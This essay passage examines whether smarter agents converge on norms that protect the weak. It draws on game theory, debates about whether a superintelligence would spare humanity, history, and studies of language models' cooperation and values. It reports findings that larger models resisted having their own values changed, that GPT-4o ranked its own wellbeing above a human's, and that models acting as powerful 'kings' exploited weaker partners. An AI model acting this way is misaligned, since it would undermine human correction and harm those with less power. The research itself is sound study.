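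The Melians' argument also applies to a superintelligent machine, which might control everything it can see without knowing whether anything stronger exists. It might even be inside a test. In the example, seizure gains 100 more than trade at a discount factor of 0.95. If a stronger observer would punish seizure with a loss of 10,000, the machine should trade if it estimates the chance of such an observer at more than 1 per cent.

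The calculation has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. A machine can also imagine an observer that admires conquest, and without evidence about what observers want, the two possibilities may cancel out.

Reputation is a more ordinary reason for restraint, since other powerful agents may refuse to deal with one that betrays its partners. But they will mostly care how it treats agents like themselves. Eating meat, for example, doesn't make it harder for a person to get a mortgage. Cruelty to the powerless damages an agent's reputation only if other powerful agents already care about the powerless or fear becoming powerless themselves.

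### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) develops the idea of stronger observers much further in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. The "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the scale of the cosmos. It could consist of galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, largely because the universe may be infinite and we may be simulated.

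The host might have norms, as clubs and countries do. Its members might agree because advanced societies all develop towards the same values, which is close to Smart's view. They might also start with different values and coordinate, either by meeting or by predicting one another's choices. If they coordinate by prediction, a civilisation could be part of an agreement with others it will never contact.

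Bostrom argues that a new superintelligence would have both prudent and moral reasons to respect these norms. The host might later be able to help or harm it. The superintelligence might also owe the host some deference, just as a traveller in a shared sleeping compartment should leave the window open if everyone else wants that, even if the traveller is strong enough to shut it. The host's members know far more than we do about nearly everything else, so they may also know more about morality. A superintelligence would be better than people at working out what the norms are, so on this view compliance could grow with capability.

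This would support the convergence claim and perhaps the proportion claim. It would support the scope claim much less because, as Bostrom says, we often don't know what the norms require. He hopes that good cosmic citizens are cooperative and modest, but the preferences they are to respect are the host's. He considers several ways civilisations might share influence over the norms, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the powerful. Under the last two, a planet with little energy and no power would have almost no say.

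One of Bostrom's cases is worse for people. Suppose civilisations that fail to control their AI nearly always produce machines with the same goal, and these machines make up most of the host. The host might then prefer that we fail too, since our failure would produce another machine with that goal. Advanced minds would have converged on a norm that is bad for everyone who built them.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

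If people can't rely on being useful or on anyone else's protection, they might still survive if a machine cares about them a little. In 2023 Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argued online about how likely that is.

Soares holds that a machine with no concern for people would kill them. He accepts Bostrom's reasons, that people are usable matter and possible threats, and adds that people might build a rival machine and that enclosing the Sun to collect its light would freeze the Earth. He points out that the horses that remain are there because some people like horses. But he thinks making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

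Christiano thought Soares far too confident. He argued that humans, the only highly intelligent species we have observed, do care a little about weaker creatures. He estimated that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents existed. An AI that killed everyone, when sparing them would take almost none of its resources, would have to be vastly less kind, perhaps giving less than a trillionth. He also argued that minds with many messy and varied desires have many chances to include some kindness. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

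Soares answered that most of the many ways to care about a creature's preferences end badly for the creature. A machine might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or might change them, as an improvement, into something they would not recognise. He doubted that even humans would just give a young alien species what it wanted, and thought they would try to teach it about friendship. Christiano replied that ordinary people who want to help someone ask first, and stop if the person objects. He thought that avoiding murdering people doesn't require an exact theory of what is good for them.

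Christiano seems right on this point, because asking others what they want is a simple habit that corrects many mistakes. Soares shifted his view slightly, granting at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that a machine with more or less random drives would keep people around and warp them to suit its preferences.

Human kindness to animals offers only limited reassurance about how powerful systems would treat the weak. People spend large sums on conservation but also slaughter tens of billions of farm animals a year. Christiano accepts that people kill cows when doing so meaningfully helps them get something else they want. Slight kindness therefore protects the weak only when the powerful have very little to gain by harming them.

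Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that it would protect people even then. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* compares asking a superintelligence for the sunlight that falls on Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. That is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, and Arnault would say no. But people on Earth already have their sunlight, so taking it would be more like Arnault robbing a stranger of $77.18. He presumably wouldn't do that, although the law gives him a reason besides kindness.

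The reply that Christiano found most compelling is that developers keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter, whereas evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were fairly dim and has had little time to remove kindness since they became clever. Training that often penalised kindness would eventually remove it, though training that rewarded kindness might strengthen it.

### Language models in repeated games

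Researchers have run many versions of Axelrod's tournaments with language models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Models played against each other and against classic programs such as Tit for Tat, and strategies that scored well got more places in the next phase. The study also varied the chance that a game would end after each round. If the players care only about points, the chance that the game continues is their discount factor.

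| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Much as the threshold of 0.5 would suggest, Google's model cooperated while the future mattered and almost stopped when it didn't. In the last tournament, where cooperation was no longer advantageous, it grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third of five phases. GPT-4o mini may have been kind or may just have failed to adapt.

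In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. Agents using these strategies then competed in populations of 12. When the three types started in equal numbers and made no mistakes, cooperative agents were the most likely to take over for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When aggressive agents made up two-thirds of the starting population and 10 per cent of all moves were mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Chance would give about 67 per cent, so cooperation had largely lost its advantage.

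The widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models and 38 games. The models were similar to one another in how well they coordinated and thought ahead, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap is probably not exact, because the largest models played only against fixed programs while the smaller ones also played each other.

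Newer models were not consistently more cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than its small ones, as the proportion claim would predict. The essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that advanced AI will tend towards cooperation, and says that any experiment in which more intelligent systems defect more would be evidence against this view. The results for OpenAI's small models come close to that, but Google's show the opposite trend.

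More memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. Letting the models see more past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it could see 80. One old betrayal could prolong retaliation. Training a different model on examples of reasoning about the future restored most of its cooperation.

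### Models whose partners cannot retaliate

Affonso's games had a known length of ten rounds, so a player's partner could not retaliate after the last one. The last round is therefore a small test of whether models cooperate with those who have little power. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they failed to take the end of the game into account.

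Other experiments give one player more power from the start. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents held back for each other's benefit when their stakes were nearly equal but switched abruptly to selfish play once the difference became large.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested unequal power more directly. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120. In the equal version, each copy could take up to $30 a round. In the unequal version, three "peasants" had that limit and chose first, and then a "king" could take any amount of what was left.

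All five of GPT-5's runs lasted the full 12 rounds when the players were equal, but none did when there was a king. Across the six models for which Borah gives full results, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 77 per cent on average with a king, and by 87 per cent when the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool.

The kings often took so much that they lowered their own scores. Each player's score for a round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes it all scores 25 and ends the game, while one that takes $15 scores 20 and the pool grows back to $120 for the next round. A king would score far more over 12 rounds by showing restraint, yet GPT-4o mini took 96 per cent of what the peasants left, and its pool collapsed almost at once.

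GPT-4o kept the pool going in all five of its runs, either because it understood the incentives better or because it was more patient. In the run that Borah shows in detail, its king took very little from the peasants until the final round, when it took a large share.

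## Whether more complex societies have protected more life and knowledge

Human history is the only long record of what happens to norms as the agents that hold them become more complex. Over about ten thousand years, bands of a few dozen foragers gave way to states with more than a billion citizens. Historians and anthropologists know a good deal about how people in these societies treated one another and their neighbours, and biologists know something about what they did to other species.

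### Norms that most societies share

The best evidence for the convergence claim comes from anthropologists' field reports. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, predicted from game theory that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property. They tested this on 60 societies, each covered by at least 1,200 pages of reports and studied by a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year.

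They searched this archive and found 3,460 paragraphs about morals, from 603 sources. Two of them judged whether each paragraph showed approval or disapproval of any of the seven behaviours. A third person, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all. Of the 962 final judgements, 961 were approving. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk respected property.

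The score of 961 to 1 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders counted a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. They also found approval of fair division in only 9 of the 60 societies, compared with 54 for respecting property. But they looked for a society that despised courage or loyalty and didn't find one.

The seven norms on the list do very little for outsiders, so two neighbouring peoples could agree on all of them and still raid each other regularly. The coders' examples of good behaviour included going to war to defend the group, avenging a dead relative, and not stealing "from your group at least".

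The list also doesn't include protecting species or knowledge. In a comment on the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban objected that many moral rules have nothing to do with cooperation, and gave the Indian ban on killing cows as an example. That rule protects living things, so it fits the content claim better, but most societies don't share it.

These norms also don't seem to depend on complexity. The reports showed six of the seven among the Ona, who hunted and gathered in Tierra del Fuego, and also six in Korea. The comparison is rough, since Curry and colleagues tended to find more norms where ethnographers had written more. The researchers could record only whether a norm was present, so they couldn't test whether people in complex societies hold it more strongly or apply it to more people.

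### The decline of violence

Smart's historical evidence for the proportion claim is mostly a decline in violence. The sociologist Norbert Elias described part of this decline in *The Civilizing Process* (1939). He argued that Europeans learned to restrain themselves, at table as well as in quarrels, as kings took control of armed force and people came to depend on longer chains of strangers. His evidence was mostly books of manners. Decades later, historians who counted killings in court records found that the English homicide rate had fallen from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Elias made his argument without these figures, so they are good evidence for it.

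In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker extended the argument to all of human history. At 21 archaeological sites of stateless peoples, violence had caused about 15 per cent of deaths on average. Pinker put the figure for the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, even counting genocides and man-made famines. He estimated that war killed about 524 people per 100,000 each year in stateless societies, compared with about 60 worldwide in the twentieth century.

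The prehistoric figures are the weakest part of this. In 2013 the anthropologist Brian Ferguson reviewed Pinker's list of sites and argued that it was a selection of unusually violent ones. Smart credits the historian Rutger Bregman with showing that life before the age of empires was much less violent than Pinker had thought, but concludes only that the curve has "more humps than Pinker portrayed". Yet if the first empires were more violent than the bands that came before them, violence rose with complexity for thousands of years before it fell.

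The figures for war have a different problem, which is that a few wars account for most of the deaths. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) studied more than 500 conflicts from the past two thousand years. They found that the recorded average considerably understates the true average, because any ordinary stretch of history probably misses the rare war that would make up most of the total. They also found no trend in the time between the largest wars.

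The peace among great powers since 1945 could therefore be luck. Suppose wars on the scale of the world wars break out at random, once a century on average. The chance of 81 years without one is then e<sup>−0.81</sup>, or about 44 per cent. Aaron Clauset (2018), a computer scientist, used data on wars between states since 1823 to estimate that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became a statistically significant trend.

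The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected in *Only the Dead* (2019) to dividing war deaths by the world's population. By this measure, a baby boom in Brazil makes a war in Korea look milder, even though the fighting hasn't changed. Braumoeller instead examined how often states used force when they had the opportunity, and how deadly their wars became. He found no general decline over two centuries, although states used force less often after the Cold War ended.

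Pinker has replied that he never claimed a huge war was impossible, and that the decline of violence doesn't depend on wars alone. He is right about homicide. Murderers usually kill one person at a time, so a century of court records contains thousands of separate events, and no single one can reverse the trend. In a statistical study of wars of all sizes between states, Céline Cunen and colleagues (2020) also found that wars probably became less deadly around 1950. But the number of conflicts has risen since then. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

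I think the fall in homicide is well established, while the fall in war may be real but is too recent to prove. Braumoeller's explanation of peace also gives reason to doubt the scope claim. He argued that states keep the peace within an international order, such as the Western alliance during the Cold War, but that rivalry between orders can make war between their members more likely.

### The dispute over moralising gods

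People in large societies often deal with strangers they could cheat and never meet again. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, belief in gods who punish such cheating helped societies grow large. If the belief came after societies had grown large, it might instead be an example of norms strengthening as complexity increased, as the proportion claim predicts.

In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019), Whitehouse, François and colleagues tried to establish whether complex societies or moralising gods came first. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over ten thousand years. They combined 51 measures, such as population and levels of government, into one score for complexity. They counted a society as having moralising gods if its people believed in a high god who enforced morality, or in any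 supernatural punishment, including karma, for unfairness, disloyalty or failing to return favours.

The earliest case of belief in moralising gods was in Egypt, around 2800 BC. In the twelve regions with data from both before and after the belief appeared, complexity grew more than five times as fast before it as after. In ten of the twelve, the belief appeared within a century of the society passing a level of complexity that corresponds to about a million people.

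Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found a serious problem with this result. Of the 801 observations of moralising gods in the analysis, 490 were labelled "unknown" in the database. Whitehouse and colleagues had treated all 490 as showing no moralising gods, and hadn't said so when describing their method. Most of these came from small societies without writing. In Hawaii, for example, moralising gods "first appeared" in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote down what Hawaiians believed.

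Beheim and colleagues then moved the first appearance of belief in moralising gods back by one century in each region. This reversed the result, with complexity growing almost twice as fast after the belief appeared as before. When they left out the unknown cases, their model put the belief's probable origin about 960 years before its first record.

At first the original team defended its choice. Within days of the criticism, one member posted a reply, *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*. The team's best argument, already made in the paper, was that in 9 of the 12 regions people had been writing for an average of 400 years before anyone mentioned a moralising god. But much early writing consists of accounts and lists, which may not show what people believed about gods.

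The authors retracted the paper in July 2021, after a reanalysis that, according to Retraction Watch, weakened their conclusions. They later published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and maintained that their original conclusions were right.

Much of the same team later studied what caused the belief. *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) replaced the yes-or-no measure with a score based on seven features, such as whether the gods punished rulers and whether they cared mainly about how people treated one another. Nineteen regions passed a complexity threshold corresponding to about 200,000 people, and moralising religion typically rose about 300 years later.

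They then tested whether a society's complexity in one century helped predict its religion in the next, after allowing for its earlier religion, neighbours and language. It didn't once they also included warfare and farming. Cavalry, better weapons and more productive agriculture predicted the growth of both complexity and moralising religion, neither of which seemed to cause the other. The results were much the same whether the team inferred that the belief was absent in earlier centuries or left out the unknown cases.

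This is a problem for Smart even if it is correct. Norms did become stronger as societies became more complex, but apparently because both changes helped societies survive wars. If a norm spreads because it helps a society defeat its neighbours, there is no reason to expect it to protect those neighbours. Turchin and colleagues add that warfare might be a proxy for some other cause, and that experiments on whether religious people behave better have had mixed results.

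Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, criticised every step of the new study and consider the question unresolved. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Big Gods and big science*, replied that these critics seemed not to have consulted the 210 pages of historical narrative and 219 pages of tables that justified their coding, and that the critics' simulation rested on false assumptions. I doubt that the existing evidence can settle which came first, because a belief leaves almost no trace until someone writes it down, and writing mostly arrived along with complexity.

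### What complex societies have destroyed and saved

Around 260 BC the Indian emperor Ashoka conquered the kingdom of Kalinga. By his own account, 100,000 people died in the fighting and he deported another 150,000. He was horrified, adopted Buddhism and gave up wars of conquest. Later, having already conquered nearly everything within his reach, he had his officials carve a list of animals that nobody was to kill, including parrots, bats and tortoises, and forbade people to burn forests without reason. This is one of the oldest surviving conservation laws.

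Modern states have also done both things, on a much larger scale.

| | Loss | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Species | More than 900 known extinctions since 1500; 48,646 of 172,620 assessed species at risk | Conservation prevented 28 to 48 extinctions of birds and mammals from 1993 to 2020 |
| Habitat | 10.9 million hectares of forest cleared each year from 2015 to 2025 | 17.6 per cent of land and 8.4 per cent of the sea in protected or conserved areas |
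| Languages | About 3,200 of some 7,100 endangered | Recordings of several hundred endangered languages in archives |
| Web pages | 38 per cent of pages from 2013 gone ten years later | One trillion pages saved by the Internet Archive |

The species counts come from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (October 2025), and the forest figure comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (2025). Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimated how many extinctions conservation prevented, and the *Protected Planet Report 2024* gives the figures for protected areas. The language counts come from the catalogue *Ethnologue*, and the Pew Research Center (2024) measured the loss of web pages.

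Only a complex society could have produced most of the entries in the right-hand column. Bolam and colleagues found that about 15 species of birds and mammals died out over the same period, so conservationists saved two or three for each one lost. The conservationists needed zoologists, captive breeding, and laws that people obeyed. Simple societies could also be very destructive. The first people to settle New Zealand exterminated all nine species of moa, which were giant flightless birds, within about two centuries.

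The loss of languages seems to come from complexity itself. Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2022) found that languages are more often endangered where there are more roads and where people spend more years at school. They estimated that 1,500 languages could stop being spoken by the end of this century. Some governments have beaten children for speaking the wrong language, but languages are often lost without anyone meaning harm. Parents want their children to get good jobs, so they speak to them in the language employers use.

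Complex societies have been much better at keeping records of species and languages than at keeping the species and languages themselves alive. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, inside an Arctic mountain, holds more than 1.3 million seed samples. When the Syrian war cut scientists off from their seed bank near Aleppo, they withdrew duplicates from Svalbard and grew new collections in Lebanon and Morocco. A seed is an unusually good record because it can grow into the plant again. A recording of a language's last speaker can't restore the language by itself, although a determined community can sometimes learn to speak it from old documents.

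The same person can both destroy and preserve knowledge. In 1562 the Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned every Maya book he could find in the town of Maní, and only four Maya books are known to survive. Landa also wrote an account of the Maya that included notes on their script, and four centuries later those notes helped scholars read the script.

### Whether protection has outgrown the power to destroy

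A society can become more restrained and still do more harm. If its destructive power grew tenfold while the share it used fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, it would do twice as much damage.

Whalers with explosive harpoons and factory ships killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. A worldwide ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, when several species had almost disappeared and cheaper products had replaced whale oil. Humpbacks have since recovered well in many places thanks to this protection, but it came after most of the killing, when there was little left to gain from more.

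Protection shows signs of catching up. Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) analysed 912 extinctions from the past 500 years and found that, for many groups of plants and animals, the rate had fallen over the past century. Forest clearing has also slowed, from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to the 10.9 million in the table. These trends are the best evidence for Smart's optimism about other species. The fall in extinctions may not last, because many of the earlier ones happened on islands where people had introduced rats and cats, while the main threat now is habitat loss. Habitat loss can take decades to cause an extinction, since a bird species can survive that long in a patch of forest too small to support it permanently.

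Some of the improvement in rich countries also comes from moving the damage elsewhere. Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove (2025) studied 24 developed countries and the forests cleared to supply them between 2001 and 2015. On average, these countries caused 15 times as much habitat loss for forest animals abroad as at home. Their citizens may sincerely love their local forests and still buy beef and timber from forests abroad.

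Nuclear restraint has to work every time. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This is encouraging, but if the risk of nuclear war were only 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be about 61 per cent. A society that became steadily gentler and then fought a nuclear war would have protected far less life and knowledge than one that had never built the weapons.

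### What one planet's history can show

Societies copy one another, so 60 societies with similar norms did not all develop them independently. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. Christianity, Islam and Buddhism, for example, spread moralising beliefs to many of the regions in Seshat. Curry and colleagues chose their sample to reduce the problem, but accept that they didn't remove it. No choice of sample could, because every society consists of humans, who share ancestors, long childhoods and a need for one another's help. The convergence claim is about agents with different origins, but all the historical evidence comes from humans.

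The historical record also overrepresents societies that survived. When Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, the Senate gave the city's libraries to local kings and ordered a translation of just one work, a farming manual by the Carthaginian Mago. Historians now know Carthage mainly through its enemies' accounts. If a gentle society was wiped out by its neighbours, its norms may be missing from historical databases.

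Rome also fell, and Alex, the reader who raised survivorship bias with Smart, pointed out that Western civilisation took more than a millennium to recover. Smart replied that it wasn't much of a fall for the network, or even for civilisation, but only for the particular organisations that made up Rome. That may be true, but only seven of Sophocles' roughly 120 plays survive complete. Someone who considers only the health of the network would hardly notice that loss.

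The argument is hardest to extend from societies to single minds, because the English became less murderous without their brains getting bigger. Baldi and Segerie, two AI researchers, list what restrains intelligent humans: innate empathy, parents, moral rules, laws, being watched by other people and, when all of these fail, the police. They note that human intelligence has still led to wars, genocides and the extinction of species, and propose building similar layers of restraint around AI systems. Most of those layers work only on someone weaker than the rest of society. Elias's nobles learned to control themselves at courts where the king had more soldiers than they did, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of how they would have acted if they had been stronger.

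## Whether AI models share more values as they grow more capable

AI developers have built hundreds of language models, some thousands of times larger than others. Researchers can ask them all the same moral questions and check whether the more capable ones agree more with one another. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the convergence and proportion claims, since historians have only one intelligent species to study. However, the models are far from independent of each other.

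### Forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and told each model to answer only "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time.

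They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their method, each event *x* has an average utility μ(*x*), which represents how much the model seems to want it, and a variance σ²(*x*), which represents how much that wavers. The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

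The fitted numbers, or utilities, predicted larger models' choices better, which they could not do if those choices were random. Circular preferences (kayak over horse, horse over parrot, parrot over kayak) fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Utilities also became more similar across models as the models scored higher on the general knowledge test MMLU, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence.

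Some of the increase may come from a drop in noise rather than a change in values. A weak model's answers contain a lot of noise, which makes its preferences look less similar to another model's than they are. Suppose the real preferences of two models have a correlation of 0.8. If only half of the variation in each model's measured utilities reflects its preferences, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. If 95 per cent does, it will be 0.76. The models would seem to converge even though their real preferences were no more similar than before.

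Many of the events are also plainly good or bad, and almost any model trained on human writing should prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found in *Value Entanglement* that some models hardly separate one kind of good from another. Asked to rate the grammar of sentences from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Two models with such a broad sense of "good" would agree about most of the 500 events even if they shared no particular ethical priorities.

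Some of the preferences were concerning. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives to save one atheist. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

Even a slight national bias will produce an enormous exchange rate if a model barely distinguishes ten lives from one. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives from a group is *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If *a* is the same for two groups, the exchange rate between them is e<sup>(b₁−b₂)/a</sup>. A rate of ten to one therefore means that changing the nationality affects the model's answers as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. Such insensitivity to the number of lives would still be a serious fault in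 a system that made decisions about lives, but it is a different fault from contempt for Americans.

Larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which fits the claim that ethics develop in proportion to complexity. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, as Bostrom would expect of any capable agent.

### How far the answers depend on the question

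Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from opinion surveys and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the order of the possible answers. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also found that the main results of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when models could answer that they were indifferent.

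In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, reworded the prompt and changed the option labels, and GPT-4o ranked the events in much the same way each time. The two sets of results are compatible because averaging thousands of choices can produce a stable ranking even if many individual answers are fragile. Averaging can also hide how weak most of the preferences are.

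A stable ranking may not be a sensible one. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the same set and wrote seven versions of each, from much less to much more desirable. They compared each version with 30 fixed statements and counted how often a model's support held steady or rose with every improvement.

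| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure. Still, the largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence did not always increase with size.

A model's answers about its preferences may have little to do with what it does, even when they are coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted about 94 per cent of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won, such as saving the lives of a certain kind of animal. Judges preferred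 work done for an outcome the model had ranked high over work done for one it had ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, about what chance would give.

The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, judges preferred their answers to those from an ordinary prompt 76.8 per cent of the time. The models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so deliberately trained values may affect a model's work even if the rest of its ranking does not.

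### Agreement with people

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the age and number of those in danger and whether they are humans or pets. Takemoto measured how strongly each factor swayed a model, then calculated the distance *D* between the model's nine numbers and those of the average participant.

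The distance shrank as the number of parameters *S* (the adjustable numbers inside a model) grew, roughly according to

*D* ∝ *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>

A model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer to people, and a model would have to be about a thousand times larger to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer to people, especially if they were small.

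This does imply some convergence. Two models that both lie within a distance *D* of the average person are at most 2*D* apart, so they must end up closer together as *D* shrinks towards zero. But they are approaching human opinion, and mostly Western opinion. Participants in the Moral Machine strongly favoured humans over pets and tended to favour people of high status over people of low status. A mind that worked out its ethics by intelligence alone would have no obvious reason to reproduce these preferences. Takemoto also leaves open whether large models are approaching a shared moral view or just answering more consistently.

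Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, found no such trend in a different comparison of 75 models. They first asked 11 models what it means for an AI system to function well, and sorted the answers into six qualities, including performance, ethics and social good. When 11 models ranked these qualities 20 times each, every model put agency, the ability to set and pursue goals independently, last every time. The models largely agreed on the other five too. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.717.

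Lau and colleagues compared ratings from the 75 models with those of 376 Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, had the highest similarity score, 0.575, while GPT-5 scored 0.296. Most of the low-scoring models ranked the qualities in nearly the same order as people did but exaggerated the differences. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average model rated agency about 7.5 points below the average of the other qualities, while people rated it 3.5 points below.

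Developers work hard to teach models how to describe a good AI system, so agreement between models on this subject is weak evidence that they share broader ethical values. It does suggest how training could make models from different companies sound alike.

### A narrow set of ideals

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. The researchers asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 imagined settings, and collected about 150,000 answers per model. They converted the answers into scores on ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as power, tradition and benevolence, and did the same for about 95,000 people who had taken the survey.

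Most models were further in their values from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Zhang and colleagues sorted the human respondents into five types and found that the leading commercial models clustered near the rarest type, people who want stimulation, power and independence. Successive models in the same family also gave more tightly grouped answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised core of values.

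Zhang and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed. The researchers list 12 leading commercial models and ten others, most of them smaller. Nine of the 12 are nearest to the rarest type, compared with one of the ten, but six of those nine come from OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are among the most capable models on the list, are nearest to a different type. These two have not converged with each other either. Claude Opus 4.6 lies 0.608 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 from it, so they must be at least 0.897 apart, which is more than the average distance of 0.527 between humans.

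The evidence that models hold a narrow range of values also needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues point out that many models vary less in their answers than the people of any country do, but this compares one model answering repeatedly with many different people. One person who took the survey repeatedly would also vary less than a country. It would be fairer to compare the differences among models with the differences among people.

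Of Schwartz's ten values, universalism is the closest to the content and scope claims because it covers the welfare of all people and the protection of nature. It ranks first for the average human in this study. It is among the top three values for four of the 12 leading commercial models and four of the ten other models. By this measure, more capable models do not give universalism more weight relative to their other values, although the scores depend on which survey questions the researchers assigned to each value.

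### Three explanations

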